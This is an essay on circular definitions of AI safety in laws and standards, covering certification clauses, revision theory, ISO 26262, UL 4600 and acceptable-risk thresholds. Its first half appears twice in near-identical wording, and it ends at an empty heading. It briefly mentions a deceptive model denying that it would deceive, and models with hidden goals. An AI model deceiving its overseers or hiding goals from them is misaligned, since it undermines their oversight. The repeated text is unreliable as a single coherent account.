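# Circular definitions of AI safety: when a requirement is written in terms of what it certifies

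## What makes a safety definition circular, and when it matters

A circular definition defines a term using that same term, either directly or through other terms. For example, a dictionary might define a hill as a rise lower than a mountain, and a mountain as a rise higher than a hill. This does no practical harm. Circularity matters more in legal definitions because they determine what people may do. Laws, technical standards and company policies now require AI systems to be "safe", "aligned" (roughly, to do what their developers or users intend) or of "acceptable risk", and they often define these terms by the judgement or certificate that is supposed to establish that a system meets them. However, a circular definition is not necessarily a bad one. Mathematicians routinely use definitions that refer to themselves, and some safety rules that look circular have a different fault.

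Suppose a statute on AI models contained this sentence: "No model may be deployed unless it is safe; a model is safe if a qualified certifier certifies it as safe." The words before the semicolon are a *requirement*, something that a system or its developer must satisfy under a law, standard or policy. A *certificate* is a formal finding that a model meets the requirement, and the *certifier* is whoever or whatever issues it, which could be a public agency, an auditing firm, an automated test or the developer itself. The clause lacks a *specification*, a statement of the required property precise enough that someone could check a model against it. The words after the semicolon, where a reader would expect one, only identify who decides whether a model is safe. An engineer who wants to comply learns whom to satisfy but not what to build. The clause is even less help to the certifier, because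 it defines safety by the certifier's own decision.

### Four forms of circularity

People use the word "circular" for four arrangements that differ a good deal in how they fail.

A *reference loop* is a chain of definitions that returns to the term it began with. A statute contains one if it defines "safe" as "certified" and its glossary, thirty pages later, defines "certified" as "found to be safe". Reference loops of any length are circular in the strict sense, since logicians apply "circular definition" to whole systems of definitions that depend on one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* makes explicit. Real legislation has such loops. US statutes define an "employee" as an individual employed by an employer, and a California text on AI defines the certifier circularly.

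*Status by certificate* is a definition under which a system counts as safe because someone has certified it, so the certificate cannot be wrong. The invented clause, on its natural reading, is of this kind. Whether it is strictly circular depends on who is applying it. A certificate is a public act, with a date and an entry in a register, so an outsider can replace "safe" with "holds a certificate" and apply the definition without circularity. But it is circular for the certifier, because she has to decide whether to certify the model *as safe*, and the definition makes its safety depend on her decision.

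*Circular Definitions of 'Good' and the Good of Circular Definitions* (Garcia, 2024) discusses two definitions of a cow taken from the philosopher Burgess. The first defines a cow as anything that King Charles *knows* to be a cow. Nobody can know a falsehood, so to confirm that Bessie meets this definition, you must first confirm that she is a cow. Lloyd Humberstone called this problem inferential circularity: nobody can check the definition's conditions without first answering the question it was meant to answer. The second defines a cow as anything that King Charles *believes* to be a cow. This definition also contains the word "cow", but it avoids inferential circularity because you can check it by asking him. "Certifies as safe" works like "believes", which is why safety defined by certificate is easy to administer. It also has the same drawback, because a certifier's mistake would make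 an unsafe system count as safe, just as the King's mistaken belief would make a horse count as a cow.

A *self-set standard* is one written by the party who must meet it or by the certifier who applies it. Suppose the invented clause instead said that a model is safe if it meets the safety standard its developer publishes. When the law takes effect, the word "safe" has no content, because no developer has published a standard. Once a developer publishes one requiring the model to refuse at least 95 of 100 listed requests for help with explosives, the content is definite, and a model that refuses 80 fails. This is not strictly circular, since the chain of definitions ends in a document that anyone can read. But legislators should worry that the same developer could have written 5 instead of 95, or could change the figure after seeing the result. A developer free to rewrite the standard after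 every test will never fail one, which in practice is equivalent to status by certificate.

*Circular evidence* for a property is evidence that is reliable only if the property already holds. For example, a developer might ask its model whether it would ever deceive a user, then submit the answer to a regulator as evidence of honesty. Honest and deceptive models would both answer no. This too falls outside the strict sense, because the circularity is in the evidence and the definition of honesty may be faultless, but it may do as much damage as the other kinds.

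### What logic asks of a definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) lays out the traditional account, on which a definition that introduces a new term must meet two criteria. The criterion most relevant to circularity is eliminability, which requires the definition to supply, for every sentence containing the new term, an equivalent sentence without it. If "bachelor" is defined as "unmarried man", for example, "three bachelors live here" becomes "three unmarried men live here". The other criterion, conservativeness, requires that the definition not make anything provable in the old vocabulary that wasn't provable before, so defining a word can't establish new facts about, say, the moon.

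A reference loop fails eliminability because no number of substitutions removes the defined term. If "safe" is defined as "certified", and the glossary defines "certified" as "found to be safe", then replacing each term with its definition brings back the word "safe".

It would be a mistake to conclude that a term must never appear in its own definition. Arithmetic defines powers by two equations, m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ · m, and the right-hand side of the second equation contains a power. But each use of it lowers the exponent by one, so the calculation has to arrive at m⁰, where the first equation (the base clause) gives a plain number:

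2³ = 2² · 2 = 2¹ · 2 · 2 = 2⁰ · 2 · 2 · 2 = 8

In their encyclopedia entry, Anil Gupta and Stephen Mackereth describe the circularity of such recursive definitions as entirely on the surface, because a theorem guarantees an equivalent definition in which the term does not recur. A safety rule can have the same form. Suppose version 1 of a model is safe if it passes test T, and any later version is safe if the version before it is safe and the update passes test U. "Version 4 is safe" then means "version 1 passed T, and the three updates since passed U", which doesn't mention safety. The rule is therefore not circular, though it might still be a bad one, since small changes can add up in ways that U misses. Without the condition for version 1, the rule would be circular, because every later version's safety would depend on version 1's and the rule would give no way to determine whether version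 1 is safe.

Some definitions that look circular turn out not to be. Others are circular, but according to one respectable theory, even those have a meaning. Gupta and Hans Herzberger conceived the theory independently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, and they and Nuel Belnap published the first papers on it in 1982. They wanted to understand the concept of truth, including paradoxical sentences such as "what I am now saying is not true". Gupta and Belnap later extended the theory to circular definitions in general.

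The encyclopedia entry's example is an invented predicate, G. A thing is G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is G, or if it is Aristotle and is not G. The theory handles this definition in steps.

1. Guess which things are G. Any guess will do.
2. Apply the definition, using the guess wherever the definition itself contains "G".
3. Treat the result as a new and better guess, and apply the definition again, as often as necessary.
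4. Repeat the whole exercise from every other possible starting guess, and compare.

If we start by guessing that everything is G, the definition returns Socrates and Plato. Applying it to that result gives Socrates, Plato and Aristotle, then Socrates and Plato again, and the two results keep alternating. If we instead guess that only Xenocrates is G, the results alternate between Socrates with Aristotle and Socrates alone. Whatever the initial guess, Socrates ends up G and Xenocrates does not, so the definition settles those two cases. Aristotle's status changes every round. Plato keeps whichever status the initial guess gave him, because the definition confirms either assumption.

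A model awaiting a decision under the invented clause is in Plato's position. The certifier will certify it if she supposes it safe and refuse if she supposes it unsafe, and either decision makes her supposition correct. Aristotle's position is harder to reach by accident, but a careless drafter could create it by requiring developers to keep every unsafe model in a sealed environment and defining a model as safe exactly when that duty applies to it. The duty would not apply to a safe model, which would make the model unsafe, and it would apply to an unsafe model, which would make that model safe.

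I think most regulators, if asked about a particular model, would say that a drafter should take little comfort from revision theory.

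## What makes a safety definition circular, and when it matters

A circular definition explains a term by using that same term, either directly or through other words that lead back to it. A dictionary that defines a hill as a rise lower than a mountain, and a mountain as a rise higher than a hill, is circular but does no harm. Legal definitions matter more because they determine what people may do. Laws, technical standards and company policies now require AI systems to be "safe", "aligned" (roughly, to do what their developers or users intend) or of "acceptable risk", and they often define these terms by the judgement or certificate that is supposed to establish them. Circularity alone doesn't make a definition bad, though. Mathematicians routinely use definitions that refer back to themselves, and some safety rules that look circular have a different fault.

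Suppose a statute on AI models contained this sentence: "No model may be deployed unless it is safe; a model is safe if a qualified certifier certifies it as safe." The words before the semicolon are a *requirement*, something that a system or its developer must satisfy under a law, standard or policy. A *certificate* is a formal finding that a model meets the requirement, and the *certifier* is whoever or whatever issues it, which could be a public agency, an auditing firm, an automated test or the developer itself. The clause lacks a *specification*, a statement of the required property precise enough that someone could check a model against it. The words after the semicolon only make safety depend on the certifier's decision. An engineer who wants to comply can learn from the clause whom she has to satisfy, but not what to build. The certifier is worse off, because she needs criteria for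 her decision and the clause provides none.

### Four forms of circularity

People use the word "circular" for four arrangements that differ a good deal in how they fail.

A *reference loop* is a chain of definitions that leads back to the term being defined, which makes it circular in the strict sense. If a statute defines "safe" as "certified", and its glossary thirty pages later defines "certified" as "found to be safe", the statute contains a loop. The length of the loop makes no difference, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* extends the phrase "circular definition" to whole systems of definitions that depend on one another. US statutes contain such a loop where they define an "employee" as an individual employed by an employer, and a California text on AI defines the certifier circularly.

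*Status by certificate* is a definition under which a system counts as safe because someone has certified it, so the certificate cannot be wrong. The invented clause, read naturally, is a definition of this kind. Such a definition is strictly circular for the certifier but not for an outsider. A certificate is a public act, with a date and an entry in a register, so an outsider can read "safe" as "holds a certificate" without needing any further definition of "safe". The certifier has to decide whether to certify the model *as safe*, but under this definition its safety depends on her decision.

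*Circular Definitions of 'Good' and the Good of Circular Definitions* (Garcia 2024) borrows two definitions of a cow from the philosopher Burgess. The first defines a cow as anything that King Charles *knows* to be a cow. To confirm that Bessie qualifies, you must first confirm that she is a cow, since nobody can know a falsehood. The second defines a cow as anything that King Charles *believes* to be a cow. The word still appears in its own definition, but you can settle the matter by asking him. Only the first definition has what Lloyd Humberstone called inferential circularity, which means that nobody can check its conditions without first answering the question it was meant to answer. "Certifies as safe" works like "believes", which makes status by certificate easy to administer. It also has the same drawback, because a certifier's mistake would make an unsafe system count as safe, just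 as the King's mistake would make a horse count as a cow.

A *self-set standard* is one written by the party that must meet it, or by the certifier that applies it. Suppose the invented clause instead said that a model is safe if it meets the safety standard its developer publishes. When the law takes effect, "safe" has no content, because no developer has published a standard. If a developer then publishes one requiring its model to refuse at least 95 of 100 listed requests for help with explosives, the content is definite, and a model that refuses 80 fails. This is not strictly circular, since the chain of definitions ends in a document that anyone can read. But legislators should worry that the same developer could have written 5 instead of 95, or could change the figure after seeing the result. A developer that can rewrite the standard after every test never has to fail one, which in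 practice is much the same as status by certificate.

Evidence for a property is *circular* if it is reliable only when the property already holds. For example, a developer might ask its model whether it would ever deceive a user, then file the answer with the regulator. An honest model with no such tendency would answer no, but a deceptive one might too. The circularity is in the evidence, and the definition of honesty may be faultless, so this case too falls outside the strict sense, though it may do as much damage as any of the others.

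### What logic asks of a definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) lays out the traditional account, on which a definition that introduces a new term must meet two criteria. Eliminability, which bears most directly on circularity, requires the definition to supply an equivalent sentence without the new term for every sentence that contains it. If a bachelor is defined as an unmarried man, "three bachelors live here" becomes "three unmarried men live here" with no loss of information. Conservativeness requires that the definition not make anything provable in the old vocabulary that was not provable before, because we cannot discover facts about the world by stipulating what a word means.

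A reference loop fails eliminability because no number of substitutions removes the defined term. If a glossary defines "safe" as "certified" and "certified" as "found to be safe", replacing each term with its definition brings back the word "safe".

It would be a mistake to conclude that a term must never appear in its own definition. Arithmetic defines powers by two equations, m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ · m, and the right-hand side of the second equation contains a power. But each use of it lowers the exponent by one, so the calculation has to arrive at m⁰, where the other equation (the base clause) gives a plain number:

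2³ = 2² · 2 = 2¹ · 2 · 2 = 2⁰ · 2 · 2 · 2 = 8

Anil Gupta and Stephen Mackereth, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, regard the circularity of such recursive definitions as superficial, because each has an equivalent definition that doesn't use the term being defined. A safety rule can have the same structure. Suppose version 1 of a model is safe if it passes test T, and any later version is safe if the version before it is safe and the update passes test U. "Version 4 is safe" then means "version 1 passed T, and the three updates since passed U", which doesn't mention safety. The rule could still be bad, since small changes can add up in ways that U misses, but it isn't circular. Without the part about version 1, the rule would be truly circular, because every later version's status would depend on whether version 1 is safe, and the rule would provide no way to determine that.

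Other circular definitions cannot be resolved this way, but a respectable theory gives even those a meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, Gupta and Hans Herzberger conceived the theory independently, and they and Nuel Belnap published the first papers on it in 1982. Those papers dealt with truth, a concept that leads to paradox in sentences such as "what I am now saying is not true". Gupta and Belnap later extended the theory to circular definitions in general.

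The encyclopedia uses an invented predicate, G, as its example. A thing is G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is G, or if it is Aristotle and is not G. Revision theory handles this circular definition in steps.

1. Guess which things are G. Any guess will do.
2. Apply the definition, using the guess wherever the definition itself contains "G".
3. Treat the result as a new guess, at least as good as the old one, and apply the definition again, as often as necessary.
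4. Repeat the exercise from every other possible starting guess, and compare.

If we start by guessing that everything is G, applying the definition gives Socrates and Plato. Applying it again gives Socrates, Plato and Aristotle, then Socrates and Plato, and the cycle repeats forever. If we instead guess that only Xenocrates is G, the results alternate between Socrates with Aristotle and Socrates alone. Whatever the initial guess, Socrates ends up G and Xenocrates does not, so the definition settles those two cases. Aristotle's status changes every round, while Plato's stays as initially guessed, because the definition makes him G if and only if he is already assumed to be G.

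A model awaiting a decision under the invented clause is in Plato's position. If the certifier supposes it is safe, she will certify it, which makes it safe; if she supposes it is unsafe, she will refuse, which makes it unsafe. A careless drafter could also put a model in Aristotle's position, though this is harder to do by accident. For example, a rule might require developers to keep every unsafe model in a sealed environment, while a definition counts a model as safe exactly when that duty applies to it. If a model is safe, the duty does not apply, so the model is unsafe; if it is unsafe, the duty applies, so it is safe.

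This should give drafters only limited reassurance. An ordinary definition gives a rule for applying a term, while revision theory gives a circular term a rule for improving guesses about where it applies. That may be enough for a philosopher describing a concept people already use, which Gupta and Mackereth give as the theory's main purpose. But a regulator needs an answer about a particular model, and in Plato's case the procedure returns whatever she guessed.

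### Three models, eight answers

Suppose a statute defines "safe" as "certified" and "certified" as "safe", and nothing else bears on either word. Given three models, each can have both labels or neither, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments are consistent with the statute. There are also eight ways to sort three models into safe and unsafe with no statute at all, so the two definitions rule out none of them.

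Logicians have a standard way to show that a set of statements fails to define a term. As Alessandro Padoa observed in 1900, it is enough to find two interpretations that satisfy all the statements and differ only over that term. The statute about A, B and C has eight such interpretations.

The LessWrong post *When are circular definitions a problem* reaches the same diagnosis with an everyday example. A tenant asks a landlord what counts as a big dog, and he says any dog that isn't small. Asked what counts as a small dog, he says any dog that isn't big. The post argues that these two answers are equivalent, so together they don't settle whether any dog is big or small. The equations x = 2y and y = x + 1 are also circular, since each gives one variable in terms of the other, but only x = −2 and y = −1 satisfy both, because each equation adds information that the other lacks. The post's practical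 example is software that sorts data into clusters. A point's cluster depends on where the clusters are, and where the clusters are depends on which points belong to them. The software updates each in turn until the result stops changing, and the result is usually sensible because the data points stay fixed throughout.

A safety definition needs an *independent anchor* to play the role of the data. This is a fact, threshold, test or outside judgement that fixes part of the definition without using the term being defined. Suppose we add to the statute the clause "no model that gives working instructions for making a nerve agent is safe", and A gives such instructions. That rules out every assignment on which A is safe and leaves four, in which B and C can each be safe or unsafe. Certifying A as safe would now be a mistake, and someone could show this by asking A for the instructions.

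The nerve-agent clause states a necessary condition. However many necessary conditions a legislature adds, the assignment on which no model is safe remains possible, so a certifier who refuses every model never makes a mistake. Ruling that out takes a sufficient condition. Suppose the statute also provides that a model is safe if it can do nothing except sort photographs of leaves by species, on a machine with no network connection, and that B fits this description. Two assignments remain, B alone or B and C, so refusing B would now be an error too, but the certifier can still decide C either way. Roughly, sufficient conditions protect developers from bad refusals, just as necessary conditions protect the public from bad certificates. Conditions that settled C and every other possible model would be a complete specification, and a drafter could then remove the word "certified" from the definition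 of "safe" without loss.

The LessWrong post is too lax for legal use in treating a small, finite number of remaining solutions as often good enough. That seems right for clustering, but in a dispute about model C, two remaining solutions are no better than eight, because the two differ on C.

### Could the certificate be wrong?

Counting assignments is a clumsy way to read a statute. Asking whether a certificate issued under the definition could be wrong is simpler and mostly serves the same purpose. The reader assumes that the certifier is qualified and honest, then tries to name a fact about the model that would make the certificate false. This is easy for the statute with the nerve-agent clause. For the invented clause alone, the only defects anyone can name are in the paperwork, such as a forged signature or a lapsed appointment.

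*Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) reviews H. L. A. Hart's contrast between law and a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer declares. It also discusses an example of Ronald Dworkin's, in which a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has to use judgement, and he can get it wrong by leaving a veteran behind. If the lieutenant instead tells him to pick any five he likes, no choice of five men would breach the order. He may still choose foolishly, and Dworkin grants that standards of rationality and fairness still apply to him. A certifier under the invented clause is in the same position as the sergeant given the second order. Her employer might dismiss her for being lazy or biased, but the model she certified would still count as safe.

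Shiner accepts the military comparison where one part of a legal system is clearly subordinate to another, as a trial court is to an appeal court. He doubts that it fits the cases that most concerned Hart, in which a court sets precedents for later courts at its own level. That doubt hardly applies to certifiers, because a legislature that delegates a decision to them has authority over them and could have given the more demanding order.

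A certificate can be wrong even if no one can appeal it. Dworkin distinguished an official whose decision no one can reverse from an official whom no standard binds. A referee's call, for example, can be final and still mistaken. Many sound legal schemes make certificates final to give people certainty, and a final certificate passes the test as long as there is something it could be wrong about.

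Defining a status by its certificate is sometimes harmless. A licensed driver, for example, is a person who holds a valid driving licence. This does no harm because being licensed is a permission, which the authority creates by issuing the licence, so there is no further fact for the authority to get wrong. Nor does anyone take "licensed" as a claim about how well someone drives, so people can call someone a licensed driver and still think they drive badly.

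"Safe" is different because people use it to draw conclusions about harm. A hospital that reads that a model is safe will let it near patients. If the statute defines "safe" as "certified", the hospital may validly infer only that a certificate exists. Inferring that the model is unlikely to injure anyone would violate conservativeness, which forbids deriving a fact about the world from a stipulation about a word. Political philosophers make a related distinction between a fair lottery, where whoever wins is the right winner because no standard exists apart from the draw, and a criminal trial, where a proper procedure can still convict an innocent man. A procedure alone can settle whether a model may be deployed, as in the lottery, but the model's risk, like the defendant's guilt, doesn't depend on the verdict. A legislature that only wants a licensing scheme could drop the word "safe" and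 write "no model may be deployed without a certificate", which would give the certifier just as little guidance but wouldn't mislead anyone about the model's risk.

There is still a serious case for defining safety by certifiers' judgement. Perhaps nobody can yet write a good specification of safety for advanced AI, and the judgement of experienced people is the best available. Garcia discusses Burgess's defence of a definition on which a thing is red if it appears red to suitable observers in normal conditions. The definition is circular but usable, because one can find out how a tomato looks to people without first establishing its colour. If certifiers could recognise safety the way people with normal sight recognise red, the invented clause would get real content from that shared skill.

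The central question is whether certifiers would agree, and only evidence can settle it. People who have never met agree about tomatoes, but two auditing firms examining the same model separately may or may not reach the same finding. The invented clause doesn't require anyone to find out, or require certifiers to agree, since one qualified certifier's approval makes the model safe even if nine others have refused. If "qualified" turns out to mean "able to tell safe models from unsafe ones", the definition is circular again. A legislature can rely heavily on experts and avoid these problems by tying safety to some fact, however rough, and treating the expert's finding as strong evidence of it.

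The test misses two problems. A self-set standard passes the test once its author has published it, because a model can then fall short of it, but passing doesn't show whether the standard is strict enough. The test also fails to detect circular evidence, where the certificate could be wrong but the evidence would look the same if it were.

### Circular, vague, unverifiable, unenforceable

Critics of a safety rule often run these four complaints together, and the remedies differ.

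The definition "a model is safe if its certifier finds it safe" is circular because no fact about the model could show the certifier's finding to be wrong.

The rule "a model must not be unreasonably persuasive" is vague. A chatbot that talks a confused pensioner out of her savings clearly breaks it and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, but sensible people would disagree about many cases in between. Gupta and Mackereth point out that "bald" has no sharp boundary either, yet is still meaningful. A certificate issued under a vague rule can be wrong, at least in the clear cases. Hart described rules as having a core of certainty and a penumbra of doubt, and officials can work outwards from the core, one decision at a time. A purely circular rule gives them no core to start from. Vagueness does have a drawback. Shiner takes up Frederick Schauer's observation that rules distribute power, and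 that a legislature that writes "fair" or "reasonable" gives much of its own power to whoever applies the rule.

The requirement "The model has no goal that it hides from its developer" is unverifiable with existing tests. It is reasonably clear, and it is either true or false of a given model, so a certificate could be wrong, but nobody can reliably show that it is. Better tests might solve this without any change to the requirement. They would not help with a circular definition, because it gives them nothing to measure.

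A statute might say "A developer must report every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" but create no regulator, penalty or right to sue. The threshold is precise and an engineer can check it from the training records, but the rule is unenforceable, so a developer can ignore it without consequence. An agency with enforcement powers would fix this without any change to the wording.

A single clause can have several of these faults, and a circular clause tends to be unenforceable too. To punish a developer for releasing an unsafe model, a prosecutor has to prove that the model was unsafe. Under the invented clause, a valid certificate defeats the charge whatever the model went on to do, so only a developer that released its model without a certificate could break the law.

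## Safety as acceptable risk, and who decides what is acceptable

Engineers defined safety long before anyone needed a definition for AI. They treat absolute safety as unattainable and call a product safe when its remaining risk is low enough to accept. This definition can seem circular because "acceptable" looks like another word for "safe". It would be circular if the only way to find out which risks are acceptable were to ask which products are safe, and the definitions of AI safety borrowed from it would then be circular too.

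### Two chains of definitions

The most general definition of safety as acceptable risk is in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which the two main international standards bodies publish for committees that draft safety standards. Carmakers use ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out ISO 26262's core definitions in order, and these build on one another much as those in Guide 51 do.

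| Term | Guide 51 | ISO 26262, as Koopman and Widen give it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | "absence of unreasonable risk" |
| Where the line falls | Risk is tolerable at a level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society" | Risk is unreasonable if, in its context, it is "judged to be unacceptable" under "valid societal moral concepts" |
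| Risk | How probable harm is, combined with how severe it would be | The same |
| Harm | Injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment | Physical injury to people |

Neither chain of definitions comes back to "safe". The definitions of risk and harm end in injuries and damage, which hospitals and insurers can count. Those in the second row each end with a phrase about society, even though "tolerable", "reasonable" and "acceptable" are near-synonyms and Guide 51 expressly treats "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as the same thing. To apply them, a reader has to look outside the document and find out what people will tolerate. A finding of safety can therefore be wrong, as when an engineer approves brakes that fail once in every thousand stops and nobody in the country would tolerate them. The Cambridge Dictionary does give a circular definition, explaining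 safety as a state in which you are safe. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) call it cyclic in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*.

The appeal to society dates back to at least 1999. Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, takes almost the same wording from the 1999 edition of Guide 51.

Neither definition names who makes the judgement. Guide 51 lists the values of society as only one of four things that can determine tolerable risk. The others are the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands the product has to meet, and factors such as "suitability for purpose and cost effectiveness". A manufacturer can assess the last of these from its own accounts. The guide also allows either the committee that drafts a standard or the standard's users, who include manufacturers,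 to carry out the risk assessment. The IEC adds, in its vocabulary for electrical energy storage, that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". So if the company that builds the product also decides what society accepts, a definition that refers to society can in practice become a standard the company sets for itself.

In *words you cannot use at GM*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, Leveson (2014) called it ridiculous to define "safe" as "acceptably safe". She asked "Acceptable to whom?" and pointed out that the people who accept a risk may not be the people who bear it. Ladkin (2014) replied that the definition was standard in Europe and that Britain's Health and Safety Executive usually took it to mean a one-in-a-million added chance of dying. A public body can therefore turn "acceptable" into a number that engineers can calculate against. But this doesn't answer Leveson's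 point about who bears the risk, and the number exists only because an agency chose one.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recount an older proposal by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr suggested that the upper limit of risk from nuclear power should equal the routine risks that people normally accept, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that technologists in a democracy should only estimate the risk, and that the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

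### Anchors, and one real loop, in the rules for driverless cars

Regulators of driverless cars, which run on AI, have had to define "acceptable" risk, and most have chosen a human driver as the independent benchmark. Nolte and colleagues report that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both treat risk as unreasonable when it is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", which repeats the word it defines. But the Act also requires a minister to issue safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Anyone with good enough accident records could show that a given car falls short of that level.

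A safety rule can avoid circularity and still set a poor threshold for acceptable risk. Several provisions of the German rules on driverless cars that Nolte and colleagues examine contradict one another, though none is circular. One requires that a car not significantly endanger people beyond the risk typical of local traffic. Another requires tests showing that the car is safer than human-driven vehicles. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver could meet the first requirement and fail the second. Other provisions forbid any hazard to life and limb, which, read literally, would keep every driverless car off the road.

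UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, comes closer to a circular definition. It relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Koopman and Widen's summary, "safe" means having an acceptable level of risk as the safety case defines it, "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case, and a safety case is an argument that the system "is safe". Substituting these definitions into one another never removes the word "safe". Koopman and Widen describe this as giving latitude to the people who write the safety case, who are responsible for defining what "safe" might mean, and don't call it circular. In practice, the safety case therefore sets the standard that it argues the system meets. UL 4600 limits this problem with long lists of matters that a safety case should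 consider, so an assessor can at least object that something has been left out.

### Attempts at a better definition

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) proposes defining safety for AI in general as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The first six words are also how an early edition of ISO/IEC's Guide 51 defined safety. Habli wants to keep established concepts from getting lost in arguments about AI. He separates the measurable part of risk, such as likelihood and severity, from the judgement of whether the risk is acceptable, which he calls social rather than technical. That judgement raises two questions: acceptable to whom, and given what other considerations? Habli answers that the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, should take part in the decision and see the trade-offs.

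Habli also notes that acceptability depends on context, which developers of general-purpose models often avoid specifying. Older machines seldom posed this difficulty. A model that gives the wrong drug dose one time in 500 might be tolerable as a study aid for pharmacology students, whose teachers will correct it, but intolerable on a hospital ward. Without a stated use, even extensive public consultation cannot settle what counts as "unacceptable risk."

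Koopman and Widen want to change more of the vocabulary. By 2023 San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Nobody had definitively shown that any of them injured a person, and in some such cases a car had stopped to avoid a crash. These incidents are hard to count as safety problems if safety is defined by physical injury from malfunctions. Totals can also mislead. Suppose driverless cars cut road deaths from 1,000 to 500 a year while pedestrian deaths rise from 150 to 300. Koopman and Widen think some of those affected would reasonably refuse to call the result acceptable, despite the lower net risk.

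Their proposal replaces a single quantity of risk with a list of limits. A system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case", and a safety constraint is a limit that stakeholder requirements place on risk or other aspects of the system. They advise against using "safe" on its own. Koopman's *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) compares the existing automotive definition to calling food non-toxic, which is a much weaker claim than calling it edible.

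This wording removes the circularity in UL 4600, because a safety case now has to argue that a system meets its constraints, and the constraints come from outside the argument. Another version, *proposed new definitions for safety* (2024), goes slightly further by making the safety case an argument about "whether or not" the system meets them, so an honest author could conclude that it doesn't. Nolte and colleagues object that existing definitions of risk already leave room for broader kinds of harm, and that the proposal's wide notion of "loss" mostly moves the complexity from one term to another. The proposal also leaves open who counts as a stakeholder. If a robotaxi company draws up its own list and omits the fire department, its cars can meet every listed stakeholder's constraints while blocking fire engines, so someone other than the company has to decide who belongs on the list.

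In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper for the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, Fearnley and Habli track how the definition of safety has changed, without defending any definition themselves. They start from the engineering definition, which limits harm to human health, property and the environment. They argue that safety has undergone "concept creep", a term from psychology for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. It has spread outwards to new kinds of harm, including algorithmic bias, the erosion of democratic institutions and human extinction, and downwards to milder ones, such as low mood after heavy use of a chatbot.

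Their account shows that at least one row of the table besides the second is unsettled. Two assessors can agree on how much risk is tolerable and still disagree about whether a model is safe, because one counts biased hiring decisions as harm and the other doesn't. This disagreement doesn't make the definition circular either. A drafter can end it by listing the harms that count, which Fearnley and Habli think a good safety case should do anyway.

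### Is a system safe if it does what its developer intended?

Some critics say that AI developers have abandoned this engineering tradition altogether. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) accuses the AI community of "equating safety measures with a system meeting its intent", a criticism that Khlaaf and Myers West repeated in 2025. If they are right, safety would by definition be a standard that developers set for themselves, because developers decide what their systems are intended to do.

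In Khlaaf's driving example, a *system requirement* might be that a driverless car gets into the correct lane before a turn. A *safety requirement* might be that the car never crosses a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reaches its lane by cutting in front of other drivers meets the first requirement but breaks the second. Khlaaf classes alignment with human values as a system requirement because it concerns what people want a system to do.

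The distinction is sound, and a recall in the United States illustrates it. Koopman and Widen describe a driving system that was recalled for a safety defect because it rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, even though its makers had programmed it to do so.

But the charge is too broad as a description of what AI developers believe. The definition of alignment that Khlaaf quotes refers to human values, and most people value not being injured, so a system that hurt them would be badly aligned even if it matched its developer's plans. She answers that even well-meant specifications produce hazards nobody foresaw. That is a good reason to assess risks separately, but it doesn't show that developers think they can skip the assessment. The harms that Fearnley and Habli collect go far beyond missed intentions, although many of their examples come from governments and academics.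 Khlaaf and Myers West's own paper provides the best counter-evidence about companies, because it criticises AI laboratories for defining safety by dangerous "capabilities". A laboratory that restricts a model because it could help an attacker is worried that the model will do exactly what its user intends. Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that the companies then choose their own risk thresholds is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the claim about intent.

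The older tradition is also partly open to this charge. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent, including its measures against risk. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions, which it defines as failures or departures from that intent. The car industry needed a companion standard, ISO 21448, for designs that work as specified but are dangerous because the specification is incomplete.

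Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic deliberation, not technologists, to set the thresholds for acceptable risk. Existing safety standards don't guarantee that. Khlaaf recommends building AI risk frameworks on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard. In Koopman and Widen's summary, that standard defines acceptable risk as whatever "the appropriate acceptance authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Under this definition, the authority's willingness to accept a risk makes it acceptable, so the authority cannot be wrong about which risks are acceptable. But the standard defines safety separately, as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. An officer can therefore accept the risk of using an urgently needed vehicle without claiming that the vehicle is safe.

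### The safety a person is entitled to expect

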